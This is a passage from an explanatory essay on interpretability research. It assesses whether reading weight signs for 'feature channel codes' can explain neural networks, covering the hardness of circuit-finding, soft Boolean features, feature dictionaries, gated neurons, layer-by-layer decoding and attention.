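| Can fixing at most u neurons at a given value change the output on one input? | Hard |
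| Do at most k neurons include a member of every circuit that reproduces the output? | Hard |

The hard questions remain hard even when the network is shallow or the requested circuit is small. For many of them, Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out five kinds of approximation, including algorithms that return a circuit at most a fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest one.

Finding a circuit that works on every input is harder still. A researcher can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it, but a network with 100 Boolean inputs has about 10³⁰ possible inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set can fail on other inputs. A well-known automated method by Conmy et al. goes through components one at a time and removes each one if the behaviour barely changes. Adolfi and colleagues argue that because this method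 runs quickly, it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

Some hard questions become manageable when one quantity is small. For example, an analyst may want to know whether the output on one input stays the same no matter which neurons in a chosen group are removed. A group of 20 neurons has about a million subsets to test, however large the rest of the network is.

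### Worst cases and trained networks

A hardness proof shows that no fast algorithm works on every network, including networks designed to be difficult. Trained networks might be easier. SAT, the problem of finding values that make a Boolean formula true, is also hard in the worst case, but modern solvers handle many large practical instances. Adolfi and colleagues show that one can translate several of the single-input circuit questions into SAT and try those solvers.

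They accept that training might produce a helpful structure, but say the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because circuit-finding methods often disagree with one another or return unfaithful circuits. The small Boolean networks are a counterexample, since comparing columns of weights was enough to recover the formula. With labelled inputs, this takes little computation even in a large layer. Checking one four-variable clause on 10,000 neurons means reading 40,000 signs. Comparing every pair of 10,000 labelled columns takes about 50 million comparisons, which a computer can do easily.

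Search cost is therefore not the main obstacle for sign-reading if codes exist and the features have labels. The argument that it will explain large models depends on five premises:

1. Large models compute largely with soft Boolean features.
2. Researchers can list those features.
3. The signs of the weights reveal the codes once one has undone the embedding.
4. Researchers can decode the layers one after another.
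5. The method can be extended to attention.

A complete explanation needs all five, but explaining a single MLP layer needs only the first three.

### Soft Boolean features

The first premise is a speculation by Adler and colleagues that soft Boolean formulas are central to many of the more complex computations in neural networks, though not to all neural computation.

A ReLU neuron with a negative bias naturally computes a soft AND, and the network trained on an AND of ORs learned to compute it with ANDs of negated variables. Each addition latent that Lindsey et al. found in a language model can also be read as an AND of conditions on the two numbers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a transcoder latent is itself a ReLU with a threshold and may make other computations look like ANDs.

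A counterexample comes from work that Adler and colleagues cite. Nanda et al. found that small networks trained on modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of a clock face, add numbers using a discrete Fourier transform. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is an angle of 270° and 5 is an angle of 150°. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. A network can do this with sines and cosines:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

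The answer depends on the exact values of the sines and cosines, so replacing each one with True or False would destroy it.

The Boolean experiments can't show how common either kind of computation is, because the experimenters chose tasks that Boolean formulas describe. One could estimate this in a language model by restricting feature values to 0 and 1, as *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) does, and measuring how much worse the model predicts text.

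### A complete list of features

Dictionaries provide the best evidence that researchers can list the features of a large model, but these dictionaries omit many concepts and change with the random initialization. Klindt and colleagues describe three steps toward firmer guarantees. First, identifiability theory, which studies when observations determine hidden quantities, shows that networks trained for classification recover the underlying features up to a linear mixture. Second, compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives conditions under which sparse coding can separate the mixture. Third, researchers check whether the results match concepts that people understand.

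Suppose a network stores two features as the pair (f₁ + f₂, f₁ − f₂). An input with only f₁ gives (1, 1), and an input with only f₂ gives (1, −1). If the features rarely occur together, nearly all points lie along these two directions, and sparse coding can find them. But if f₂ never occurs without f₁, the points lie along (1, 1) and (2, 0). Sparse coding would then tend to produce one feature for "f₁ without f₂" and another for "both", which is the absorption seen in dictionaries. The guarantee therefore depends on its assumptions about how features occur together. Predicting the next token is a kind of classification, so the theory is relevant to language models, but reading the code also requires the features of the middle layers.

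A list must also have some level of detail. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "scientist" feature that splits into Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer in a larger dictionary. The paper proposes to handle this with renormalisation, a framework from physics for describing one system at several scales. Each step averages over the finest details and then adjusts the remaining description so that its large-scale predictions stay correct. Details whose influence shrinks with each step are irrelevant at the larger scale.

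In a network, this could allow several feature lists to be correct, each at a different scale, which would remove some of the apparent non-uniqueness. Greenspan and colleagues hope for guarantees "or at least diagnostics" that show when an analyst can ignore the finer details, but their paper is a research agenda. A safety guarantee has to cover the worst case, which would be difficult because statistical physics mostly deals with typical behaviour. Typical and worst cases can differ greatly, as they did for VPD's random and adversarial masks.

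### Signs in a wide layer

The small networks support the third premise well, including those in which Bebchuk and Shavit let the embedding change during training. In a wide layer, however, signs alone may not be enough. If a layer has 10,000 neurons with random signs and half of them are positive witnesses, about 310 positive witnesses, give or take 17, will have four positive weights on any given clause by chance, so a real code of 20 neurons would be hard to distinguish from these chance matches. This problem did not arise in the 50-neuron network because most of the weights outside its codes were negative. Without a similar pattern in large models, an analyst would also have to use the sizes of the weights.

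Many current language models pose another difficulty. Their MLP neurons are gated, which means that each one multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs x:

output = g(a · x) × (b · x)

Here g is an activation function, and a and b are two lists of weights. Reversing the signs of b and of the neuron's output weights leaves the network's computation unchanged but turns every positive witness into a negative one. The definition of a witness would need to change before it could be applied to these models.

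No direct test of sign codes in a pretrained model had come to light by October 2026. Adler and colleagues leave it to future research to find out how far production networks contain Boolean features and their codes. Three related papers study the neurons or weights of language models in other ways:

- *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits the weights of single neurons into channels associated with tokens, and a language model then describes each channel. The tokens act as labels, as in a Boolean network, but a channel belongs to one neuron while a code extends over several.
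- *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) builds features from groups of neurons. Feature channel coding makes the further claim that all the inputs of a feature have matching weights on its group.
- *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If one neuron is enough to carry such a feature, there is no code to find.

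GPT-2 small would be a reasonable place to start, because its neurons aren't gated and each MLP layer has 3,072 of them. For the phrase "New York", a researcher could calculate an early layer's weights on "York" as the current token and on "New" as the previous token. The weights on "New" would be calculated through an attention head that copies information from the previous token. If the 100 largest positive weights for each word were on random neurons, the two sets would share about three neurons. An overlap of 20, with only about three for mismatched pairs of words, would suggest a code. Removing the shared neurons should then disturb predictions after "New York" more than predictions after either word in other phrases.

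### One layer after another

Adler and colleagues use networks with several outputs as a stand-in for a second hidden layer, since each output is a new feature computed from the same neurons. In their two-output network, each formula had eight clauses, and the 32 hidden neurons divided into three groups. One group coded for the first output, another for the second, and the remaining 12 neurons were negative witnesses for both. A neuron that coded for one output had only a small weight to the other. With three outputs, about nine neurons coded for each and only three or four were negative witnesses.

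This division made the codes easy to read, but it can't continue indefinitely as the number of features grows. A middle layer in a real network may compute more features than it has neurons, so most neurons would have to help compute several features. The four-output networks, whose accuracy fell sharply, already had as many clauses as hidden neurons, although Adler and colleagues say these networks still showed signs of codes.

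Decoding errors are another obstacle because they compound across layers. If a decoder were 93% accurate on every layer, as it was on the pattern network, and its errors were independent, it would get all of ten layers right only 48% of the time. Taking each layer's features from a sparse autoencoder would avoid this, because an analyst could then study a layer without decoding the earlier ones.

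The proposed matrix D is also limited by being linear. Shi and colleagues report that, to recover every combination of active features, a single linear map needs a width nearly proportional to the square of their number. Sparse optimisation, which searches for the fewest features that fit the activations, can do this with a width roughly proportional to the number itself. For 100 active features, the widths are 10,000 and 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. Approximate feature values might be enough for reading codes, but nobody has shown how accurate they need to be.

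The proposal does not account for the residual stream in transformers, which carries features from each layer to all later ones. An analyst studying the twentieth layer would have to keep track of features from all 19 earlier layers.

### Attention

Researchers have already explained some attention mechanisms from the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of components that directs attention to recent tokens. Adler and colleagues cite Palumbo et al., who worked out the algorithm used by a transformer they trained on 2-SAT, a version of SAT in which every clause is an OR of two variables or their negations. Neither explanation relied on feature channel codes.

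Applying sign-reading to attention would require a different kind of table, with one entry for each ordered pair of features. An attention head multiplies queries by keys, so reversing the signs of both its query and key matrices leaves every attention score unchanged. The signs are therefore meaningful only in the product of the two matrices. Given a list of features, an analyst could use this product to tell whether feature i in the current token raises or lowers the score of a token with feature j. A million features would give 10¹² entries per head.

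Even a correct table of signs wouldn't determine where a head attends, because the tokens share a fixed total of attention. A token with a score of 2 gets 88% of the attention if the only other token has a score of 0, but 27% if the other token has a score of 3. The effect of a positive entry therefore depends on the rest of the text, whereas a positive weight on a ReLU neuron always raises that neuron's input.
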